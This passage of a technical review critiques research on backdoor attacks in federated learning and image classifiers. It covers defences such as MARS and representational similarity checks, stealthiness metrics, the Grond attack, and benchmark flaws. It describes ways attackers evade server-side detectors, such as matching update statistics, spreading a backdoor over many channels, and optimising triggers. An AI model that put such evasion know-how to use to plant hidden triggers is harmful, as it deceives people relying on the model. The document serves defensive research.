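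Imitating benign updates can also leave a pattern. In one experiment reported by Wan and colleagues, four of 20 clients used 3DFed, an attack that adapts to the server's defences. The malicious updates had cosines of about −0.08 with benign updates and with one another, while cosines between benign updates ranged more widely, from −0.54 to 0.77.

Wan and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity fails to distinguish the two groups. This is right for a detector that looks for unusually high or low values, but if a client's cosines with all the others are close to −0.08, their lack of variation is unusual. A server could measure the spread of each client's cosines as well as their average. Attackers who learned about this check might evade it by adding the spread to their training objective too.

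### Measuring how strongly neurons react

A trigger usually changes an image only slightly but has to change the model's answer completely, so some neurons must amplify the difference. Wan and colleagues' defence, MARS, measures this potential for amplification by estimating the Lipschitz constant of each neuron in each client's model. The constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in the neuron's output to the change in its input that caused it. If a neuron's constant is 3, a change of size 0.1 in its input can change its output by at most 0.3.

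The server can estimate these constants from the weights alone, without images or knowledge of the trigger. For each client, it takes the highest 5% of the values in each layer and joins them into one list. It then groups the clients into two clusters by how similar their lists are and rejects the cluster with the higher values. If the two clusters are very close, it keeps both.

Backdoors in different clients' models may use different neurons, so the order of the values in a list shouldn't matter. MARS therefore compares the lists using Wasserstein distance. For lists of equal length, this is the average difference between values in the same position after both lists are sorted. Suppose two malicious clients have the lists (9, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 9), and a benign client has (2, 2, 2). The Wasserstein distance is 0 between the malicious lists and 3 between either of them and the benign list.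 The corresponding Euclidean distances are 11.3 and 7.1, so by that measure each malicious list is closer to the benign list than to the other malicious list.

The choice of distance made a large difference against CerP on CIFAR-10.

| Distance between the lists | Malicious models rejected | Benign models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 100% | 0% |
| Euclidean | 35% | 51% |
| Cosine | 33% | 58% |

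All three rows of the table compare lists of Lipschitz constants, so they show only that Euclidean and cosine distance are unsuitable for lists whose order is arbitrary. They don't show that Wasserstein distance is better than Euclidean distance for comparing updates. Multi-Krum detected the same attack perfectly on the same dataset by applying Euclidean distance to the full parameters.

The results for 3DFed are better evidence that measuring something other than distance and angle helps. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum rejected none of the malicious updates and 25% of the benign ones, while MARS rejected all of the malicious ones and no benign ones.

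The theory behind MARS supports it less strongly than these results suggest. Wan and colleagues prove that a trigger can change a neuron's output by no more than the product of the neuron's own constant, the constants of all the earlier layers and the size of the trigger. This is only an upper limit, so a neuron with a high constant may not react to the trigger at all. They keep only the neuron's own constant because the other factors are the same for every neuron in a layer. This reasoning justifies comparing neurons within one model, but MARS compares different clients' models, whose earlier layers can have different constants.

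Wan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about MARS and trained with a penalty on the Lipschitz constants. With a weak penalty, MARS still rejected every malicious model. With a stronger one, the malicious models' constants fell below those of the benign models, and MARS accepted all of the malicious models and rejected 97.5% of the benign ones. The global model's accuracy fell to 10%, so this attack would not have stayed hidden for long.

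A modified version of MARS kept the larger group instead of the one with lower values, and it again rejected every malicious model. However, this version needs most clients to be honest, whereas the original worked even when 95% of them were malicious.

The stronger penalty failed against the modified version because it pushed the constants too far, which left the two groups easy to separate. A harder test would use attackers who trained their models to match the distribution of the benign constants instead of making the constants as small as possible. This result is only weak evidence that MARS would detect them.

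### Comparing what the models do

The server can also ignore the parameters and compare the models' outputs. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the server runs every client's model on the same clean test images, 100 from each class. For CIFAR-10, this gives 1,000 output vectors per model. The server then computes the cosine distance between every pair of a model's vectors, 499,500 distances in all, to measure which images produce similar outputs.

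The server then measures how strongly these numbers correlate between clients. Benign models should show largely the same pattern, with trucks similar to one another and different from dogs, but training on false labels may disturb it. The server removes clients that are much more isolated than their nearest neighbours, then repeats the calculation on the rest, because several malicious clients can make one another look less isolated.

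Comparing models' outputs avoids some of the problems with measuring distance between their parameters. For example, a client can rescale a ReLU neuron's weights in a way that leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the client's update may then look very unusual.

In experiments with ten clients and non-IID data from CIFAR-10, the method wrongly flagged 3% of benign clients and missed 3% of malicious ones. A detector that looked for anomalies in the updates wrongly flagged 17% of benign clients and missed 12% of malicious ones. The malicious clients trained on images with a square patch, for more passes than the benign clients, but they did not train their models to look normal. The results therefore don't show how the method would perform against 3DFed or DarkFed.

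The method requires a benign majority and clean test data, which MARS does not need. Zhang and colleagues argue that if an attacker knows about the method, either the malicious model behaves like the benign ones and its backdoor has a negligible effect, or it behaves differently and the server removes it.

This dilemma is plausible for attackers whose only option is to poison fewer images, but it doesn't hold in general. The server checks the models only on clean images, where a backdoored model behaves almost normally. The black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that a model with normal outputs on clean images can still carry a powerful backdoor, although a federated server would probably reject the components the construction adds to the model. An attacker could also make the pattern of similarities a training target, as with any other measure.

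### The case for Manhattan distance

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, still compare updates by their parameters but argue that Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences, suits them better than Euclidean distance. Under certain conditions, as the number of dimensions $d$ increases, the gap between the nearest and the farthest of a set of random points grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ for Manhattan distance but stays about constant for Euclidean distance. They conclude that Manhattan distance distinguishes better between updates with millions of parameters.

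The gap is larger partly because Manhattan distances are larger. For random vectors with a million independent standard normal coordinates, the Manhattan length averages about 798,000 with a standard deviation of about 603, and the Euclidean length averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Relative to the average, the variation is 0.076% for Manhattan length and 0.071% for Euclidean length. Manhattan distance therefore loses almost all of its advantage, and the small difference that remains does not show whether malicious updates differ from benign ones.

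Manhattan length can also be less sensitive to a change than Euclidean length. In the example with 100 changed coordinates, Manhattan length rises from 1,000 to 1,001.9, or 0.19%, while Euclidean length rises by 2%. Euclidean length squares each coordinate, which gives large coordinates more weight and helps when the change is sparse.

Huang and colleagues' defence describes each client by three numbers: the Manhattan and Euclidean lengths of its update, and the cosine between its local model and the global one. The server measures how far each client's numbers are from the other clients', adjusting for differences in scale and for correlations between the three, and removes the most unusual clients.

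The three numbers were tested separately and together on CIFAR-10. The most difficult attack trained on rare images and kept the Euclidean length of its updates within a limit. Without a defence, its success rate was 55.1%.

| Numbers the server used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Manhattan length | 64.8% |
| Euclidean length | 54.1% |
| Cosine | 66.8% |
| Manhattan and Euclidean length | 67.4% |
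| Euclidean length and cosine | 63.8% |
| Manhattan length and cosine | 6.6% |
| All three | 3.1% |

Manhattan length was no better than Euclidean length when the server used either one alone. The experiment therefore supports combining Manhattan distance with cosine similarity, not the claim that Manhattan distance is better on its own. It also shows that values can be unusual in combination even when each looks normal separately. For example, someone very tall and very light may stand out even if their height and weight are each within the usual range.

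An attacker who knew about this defence would have to match three numbers and the relationships between them. That would still leave almost all of the update's million dimensions free. None of the four attacks in the experiments tried to match them.

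## Do the two measures agree with other evidence of stealthiness?

If feature overlap, update similarity and other measures of stealthiness all reflected one underlying property, an attack that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. Tajalli and colleagues tested this for image classifiers by measuring how well the same attacks were hidden in the inputs, features and parameters. They found moderate agreement between features and parameters, but almost none between inputs and features. Their study didn't include federated updates, so evidence on update similarity must come from tests of defences.

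### Ten attacks measured in three spaces

The study covers ten attacks, four image datasets and three network designs. Its main comparison uses a ResNet18. The researchers trained nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates on each dataset. The tenth, DFBA, edits a finished model and has no poisoning rate, so it adds only one model per dataset. This gives 76 configurations.

For these configurations they computed ten input metrics, such as the size of the change to the pixels, and three feature metrics and three parameter metrics. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between pairs of metrics, which is 1 if both put the configurations in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

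| Metrics compared | Average correlation within each dataset | All datasets pooled | 95% interval, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
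| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

The intervals are wide because the researchers resampled whole attacks, and there were only ten. They did this because configurations of the same attack resemble one another. The results support the claim that a trigger's visibility poorly predicts the traces it leaves inside the network. They are weaker evidence for the trade-off that Tajalli and colleagues emphasise, in which attacks with less visible triggers leave larger traces in the parameters. The correlation between stealthiness in the input space and in the parameter space is negative, but its interval includes zero.

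The next table gives each attack's average footprint as a percentile among the configurations for the same dataset, where 0 is the smallest.

| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
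| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack had the smallest footprint in the inputs, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. Grond, from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025), was the most balanced, with a worst percentile of 0.42. These percentiles only rank the attacks against one another, so an attack at 0.19 could still be easy to detect if the other nine were easier.

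The feature rankings depended partly on the network. On CIFAR-10, the order of the attacks was similar for ResNet18 and VGG16, another convolutional network, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was only 0.35 between ResNet18 and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Some attacks barely worked on the transformer, which probably explains part of the difference.

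### Scores from a t-SNE plot

Two of the three feature metrics are closely related to the plots in backdoor papers. One is the silhouette score, computed with all the poisoned samples in one group and the clean ones in another. The other is a new metric, the class-specific Davies-Bouldin index (CDBI), for attacks whose poisoned samples cluster by original class.

Let $B_t$ be the clean samples of the target class, and let $P_p$ be the poisoned samples that originally came from class $p$. For each group, $\mu$ is the mean position and $S$ is the average distance from that mean. The index averages a ratio over the set $\mathcal{P}$ of original classes:

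$$\mathrm{CDBI} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{S(B_t)+S(P_p)}{\|\mu_{B_t}-\mu_{P_p}\|}$$

A high value means that the groups are wide compared with the distance between them, so they overlap.

Suppose half the poisoned samples are dogs and half are horses, and they form two tight groups 10 units to the left and right of the trucks. A poisoned dog is about 1 unit from the other dogs and 20 from the horses, so its average distance to the other poisoned samples is about 10.5, compared with about 10 to the trucks. The silhouette score is therefore slightly negative, which suggests overlap, although neither group touches the trucks. If $S$ is 2 for the trucks and 0.7 for each poisoned group, the CDBI is 0.27, which correctly indicates a clear gap.

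WaNet's poisoned samples split up by original class in this way. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, WaNet was the third best hidden of nine attacks by the silhouette score but seventh by the CDBI. The silhouette score seems to have made WaNet's samples look better hidden, although Tajalli and colleagues warn that it can make such split-up samples look worse hidden than they are.

The researchers computed both scores on two-dimensional t-SNE embeddings with a perplexity of 30, so distortions in the embeddings affect the scores. To check how much this mattered, they recomputed the CDBI from the original 512 features for 54 configurations. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.52 on CIFAR-10, 0.53 on CIFAR-100 and 0.84 on Imagenette. Changing the t-SNE seed had little effect on the ranking, with average correlations of at least 0.93. The CDBI ranking is therefore repeatable,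 but it partly reflects the embedding rather than the features.

The third feature metric, the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD), measures how far the distribution of triggered images has shifted from that of clean ones along directions that help to separate them, without using t-SNE. Within datasets, the silhouette score and the CDBI have a correlation of 0.78. The average for all three pairs of feature metrics is 0.61, so the correlations of these two with the DSWD must average about 0.53. That is not much higher than the agreement between feature and parameter metrics, 0.42.

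The silhouette score and the DSWD disagree about whether Adap-Patch or WaNet is better hidden. In their lower-rate configurations on CIFAR-10, both attacks had an ASR above 90%. The silhouette score was 0.05 for Adap-Patch and 0.38 for WaNet, so Adap-Patch seemed far better hidden. But the DSWD was 1.91 for Adap-Patch and 1.62 for WaNet, which reverses the order. This may be partly because the silhouette score uses poisoned training samples while the DSWD uses triggered test images, and Adap-Patch has a stronger trigger at test time. A curator and a user of the finished model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which attack is better hidden.

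### Channels of a finished model

The parameter metrics examine channels, the parallel feature maps that a convolutional layer produces. One, the UCLC, is an upper limit on a channel's Lipschitz constant, the kind of quantity that MARS estimates for neurons. Another, the trigger-activated change (TAC), is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added to an image. A channel can have a high UCLC without responding to the trigger, or respond to the trigger without affecting the model's answer. Tajalli and colleagues therefore introduced a third metric, the TUP, which combines the two for each channel $j$:

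$$\mathrm{TUP}_j = \frac{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{clean}}}\cdot \mathrm{UCLC}_j$$

Dividing by the TAC of a clean model corrects for triggers that would change the activations of any network.

DFBA's results depend heavily on how the channels are summarised. The attack places its backdoor in a single channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, its reported TAC was 413, while no other attack exceeded 15. Its TUP was only 10.2, lower than the 16.2 for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, because the researchers averaged TUP over all the channels in the last convolutional layer. An average over hundreds of channels can hide one extreme value, much as the length of an update can hide a hundred changed coordinates.

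Retraining can also change how attacks rank by UCLC. When the researchers retrained four attacks with different random seeds, their UCLC rankings were unrelated between runs, with an average Kendall correlation of −0.07. The TUP gave the same ranking every time.

These metrics describe channels in one finished model, not the similarity of updates, and the study had no clients, rounds or server. A backdoor that depends on a few highly sensitive channels might arrive in an update with a normal length and angle, and an unusual update might leave no prominent channels after averaging. The correlation of 0.42 between feature and parameter metrics therefore doesn't support the FTA paper's argument that updates will be similar because features overlap.

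### A failed backdoor leaves little trace

A backdoor can have a low DSWD and TAC because it is well hidden or because the network never learned it. On Imagenette, BppAttack had an ASR of 73.6% at a poisoning rate of 5% but only 1.0% at 0.3%. The DSWD fell from 1.34 to 0.04 and the TAC from 59.2 to 0.4. The second model had almost no backdoor, but these two metrics alone would suggest an extremely well-hidden one.

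Failed attacks mainly affect the feature and parameter metrics. The input metrics stay the same because the trigger changes the image by the same amount whether or not the network responds to it. Feature and parameter metrics can appear to agree when attacks fail, because both are low when there is little to measure. When Tajalli and colleagues removed configurations with an attack success rate below 60%, the pooled correlation between these two spaces fell from 0.35 to 0.29.

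This filter left 61 of the 76 configurations, and a stricter one at 80% left 51. BppAttack, Adap-Patch and Grond still had the smallest footprints in their respective spaces. But Adap-Patch had only two of its eight configurations left after the first filter and one after the second, and Grond had five left after the first and one after the second.

The researchers therefore retrained the one remaining configuration of each attack, varying the seed and the target class, to get 15 runs per attack. The ASR reached at least 80% in all of Grond's runs and 13 of Adap-Patch's. Adap-Patch's silhouette score ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, lower than in any of 28 comparison models with other attacks. However, its poisoning rate was 0.3%, compared with 5% for those models. In the main results on CIFAR-10, the silhouette score for Narcissus fell from 0.49 at 5% to about zero at 0.3%, although its ASR stayed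 above 98%. Adap-Patch's low silhouette scores may therefore be partly due to its lower poisoning rate. Its DSWD values overlapped with those of the comparison models.

The same attack can also vary widely in strength between training runs. Across five random seeds on CIFAR-10, WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with weaker backdoors, and 8.9 to 9.6 in the others. A researcher who trained several models and reported the one with the lowest TUP would probably choose a weak backdoor.

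The same pattern appeared in the study of vertical federated learning by Zhao and colleagues, where the AUC fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.6–0.7 when the attack was weak. Their score for the size of an embedding $x$, the vector that a contributor sends, is

$$S(x)=\min\bigl(1,\ 2(1-F(r(x)))\bigr),$$

where $r(x)$ is the embedding's largest entry, ignoring sign, and $F$ is the share of training embeddings with a smaller value. An embedding at the median scores 1, and one above 99% of the others scores 0.02.

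The AUC probably stayed above 0.5 because many of these attacks add the trigger directly to the embedding, which changes it detectably even if the trigger doesn't affect the central party's model. The score would also miss malicious embeddings that were unusually small, because it flags only unusually large values and gives every embedding below the median the maximum score of 1.

Researchers also need to measure the footprint and the ASR at the same point in training. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the ASR fell from 100% to 0% within two passes through the data and was back at 100% two passes later. Researchers who combined a low footprint from one pass with a high ASR from another would report a backdoor as both hidden and effective when it was never both at once.

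### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Xu and Koffas's experiments cover 12 existing attacks, their own attack, Grond, and 17 defences. Nine of the defences modify the finished model. Four of these prune it by removing suspicious channels, and five fine-tune it, usually on a small set of clean images. The table shows the ASR for some of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18. FT-SAM is a fine-tuning method that uses sharpness-aware minimisation.

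| Attack | No defence | Average after pruning | Average after fine-tuning | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 2.8% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% | 24.0% |
| Grond, 5% poisoning | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% |

FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate of all 12 existing attacks to 24% or less. WaNet and BppAttack, whose triggers are hard to see, were easier to remove than BadNets, whose patch is visible. Some methods removed Adap-Blend, which was designed to make features overlap, but others didn't. Hard-to-see triggers or overlapping features therefore didn't protect these backdoors from defences that act on the parameters.

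The result is less general than it appears from the CIFAR-10 figures. Xu and Koffas tried three of the nine defences on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using a different network. One existing attack, AdvDoor, kept an ASR of 98.9% after FT-SAM and more than 60% after each of the other two defences.

Removing a backdoor also differs from detecting one. A buyer can fine-tune every model they receive without knowing which ones have a backdoor. Plain fine-tuning reduced WaNet's ASR to 1.0%, but the buyer would not have learned that WaNet was there. These figures measure how well a backdoor survives changes to the model, which matters to an attacker but is different from stealth.

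Xu and Koffas's analysis of channels is closer to a test of stealth. They found that existing attacks gave some channels a much higher TAC than the rest. Pruning those channels removed the backdoor in all ten attacks they examined this way, while largely preserving clean accuracy. The backdoor was therefore concentrated enough to be separated from the model's ordinary functions. But computing the TAC requires the trigger, so this is an oracle test, like fitting a boundary with the true labels.

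### Grond as a counterexample

Defences that act on parameters don't stop every backdoor. During training, the Grond attack repeatedly suppresses channels whose UCLC stands out, which spreads the backdoor over many channels. Its average ASR stayed between 85% and 94% after pruning or fine-tuning, depending on the poisoning rate. Five detectors that inspect whole models flagged at most 5 of the 20 Grond models at each rate.

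Grond's low rank in the parameter column of the tri-space study is weaker evidence, because the attacker trains the model to keep the UCLC low and the TUP includes the UCLC. Grond's 15 runs overlapped with the comparison models on the TAC, which Grond doesn't target directly. The two studies also share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

Xu and Koffas argue that feature overlap is a by-product of hiding the backdoor in the inputs and parameters. They support this partly with a t-SNE plot in which Grond's poisoned samples mix with the target class at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. But at 5%, Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.44 for Grond on CIFAR-10, close to Blend's 0.47, so the overlap may not hold at the higher rate.

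A dataset curator using the detection method CT would have caught Grond at a poisoning rate of 5%. CT, which trains a network on the suspect data mixed with randomly labelled clean images, found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned samples and flagged only 1.4% of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, it found 115 of 1,250 and flagged 14.8% of the clean ones. The attacker in Xu and Koffas's scenario supplies a finished model, so the buyer may never see the training data.

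Grond's triggered inputs can be distinguished from clean ones, although the summary of its success doesn't mention this. IBD-PSC, a detector that works on individual inputs, had an AUC of 0.9996 for BadNets but only 0.06 for Grond at a poisoning rate of 1%, and it detected none of Grond's triggered inputs. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so an AUC of 0.06 means that triggered inputs almost always scored lower than clean ones. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.94. A defender who treated only high scores as suspicious would miss this difference.

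Grond's resistance to FT-SAM also depends on the network and on how the attacker creates the trigger. With a DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced Grond's ASR to 24% or less. With an InceptionNeXt-Tiny, the ASR after FT-SAM was 90% when the attacker used the same architecture to create the trigger, but 2% when the attacker used a ResNet18.

### Defence evasion as a yardstick

Since every metric misses something, researchers might prefer to test whether a backdoor gets past working defences. This evaluates a complete decision, including thresholds and false alarms, but it brings back the ASR problem, because a weak backdoor is easier to remove.

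Tajalli and colleagues tried to correct for this when they tested their attacks against ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They used regression to estimate how much of each footprint and each defence outcome the dataset and the ASR before the defence could explain. They then correlated the unexplained differences, called residuals. A positive correlation means that attacks with smaller footprints evaded the defence better than their dataset and initial ASR would predict.

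The associations were strongest when the metric and the defence concerned the same space. For example, feature metrics were most closely associated with the results of detectors that examine features. No metric predicted the results of every defence. With only ten attacks, the individual correlations are uncertain. Still, the pattern supports using feature overlap to explain how a backdoor evades a feature detector, but not to predict that it will evade another kind of defence.

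The same attack and defence can also give different results under different experimental settings. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a common test system for federated backdoors, compares attackers who poison whenever the server selects them with attackers who all take part in one round and greatly enlarge their updates. The table shows the average ASR for a fixed patch on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging.

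| Server's rule | Repeated poisoning | One round with enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Krum did well against repeated poisoning but poorly against the enlarged updates, probably because those updates were far from the benign ones but close to one another. The trimmed mean had the opposite result. A paper that tested only one schedule could report that the attack evades Krum but not the trimmed mean, or the reverse. The results also depend on the dataset, since Krum reduced the single-round attack to 0.6% on handwritten characters.

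Some published results also depend on faulty code. Dao and colleagues found that the code for the 3DFed attack miscalculated the distances between clusters in its version of the DeepSight defence. This made DeepSight much less likely to detect malicious updates, so evading that version does not show that an attack can evade a correct implementation.

Even with correct code, the ASR under a defence is a poor measure of whether the server detects the malicious updates. IBA, which optimises its trigger against the global model, had an ASR of 100% under Multi-Krum. Yet Multi-Krum identified 82% of the malicious updates, and 82% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Dao and colleagues had given it the number of malicious updates in each round. They conclude that detection against such attacks falls to nearly random levels, but their figures for Multi-Krum contradict this.

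The trigger itself may explain how the attack succeeded despite this. Dao and colleagues report that optimised triggers achieved an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had sent a malicious update. Much of the final ASR may therefore come from a pattern that also makes clean models misclassify, and the same may be true of FTA.

FLAME did worse than chance against the fixed patch. Only 4% of the updates it rejected were malicious, whereas rejecting clients at random would give about 15%, given the number of attackers. If the figures are pooled over rounds, FLAME rejected about 12% of malicious updates and nearly half of benign ones. As in Yang and colleagues' tests of Multi-Krum, the malicious updates looked more typical than the benign ones.

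Evading a defence is even less informative if nobody uses it. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning and lists a robust aggregation rule such as Krum for only three. On the others, an attacker may not need to make updates look normal, because the server has no built-in check that compares them.

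Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring stealth by the global model's accuracy on clean data, averaged over the last 10% of rounds, and by how much that accuracy fluctuates. They average the ASR over the same rounds so that one lucky round can't determine the result. An attack can look better on final ASR alone than it does on these measures. With one proportion of malicious clients, the DBA attack reached a high ASR on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, but clean accuracy collapsed.

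Like other accuracy criteria, this one describes what a user would notice, not what a server would find if its operator started comparing updates.

### The proposed reporting template

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the threat model, the poisoning rate, clean accuracy and the ASR alongside the footprints. For inputs, they ask for both a pixel-level and a perceptual metric where possible. For features, they ask for a measure of overall separation, plus one such as the CDBI if the poisoned samples may split up by class. For parameters, they ask how strongly channels respond to the trigger and how much those channels influence the output, if the evaluator can access the model's internals. A claim of stealth should specify the space it refers to, and a broad claim needs at least one metric from each space.

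The template would have prevented several of the problems above, especially the failed backdoors that appear well hidden. It doesn't require researchers to compute the feature scores from the original features, although the paper's own check shows why this matters. It also includes measurements but not a detector's error rates.

For federated learning, the template leaves out the updates that clients send to the server. A researcher could fill in every item for the final global model without reporting anything the server received during training. The missing items include the lengths, distances and angles of updates in each round, and how much these vary among benign clients. Dao and colleagues' results suggest also reporting how often malicious clients take part, whether they enlarge their updates, whether they share a dataset, and the server's learning rate, since all of these affected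 the attacks in their experiments.

Researchers could also adapt the parameter metrics by computing the TAC and UCLC for the malicious client's model before averaging, for benign clients' models in the same round, and for the global model after averaging. Comparing these values with the distances and angles between the same clients' updates would directly test whether update similarity agrees with the channel metrics, a test that was not possible in the tri-space study.
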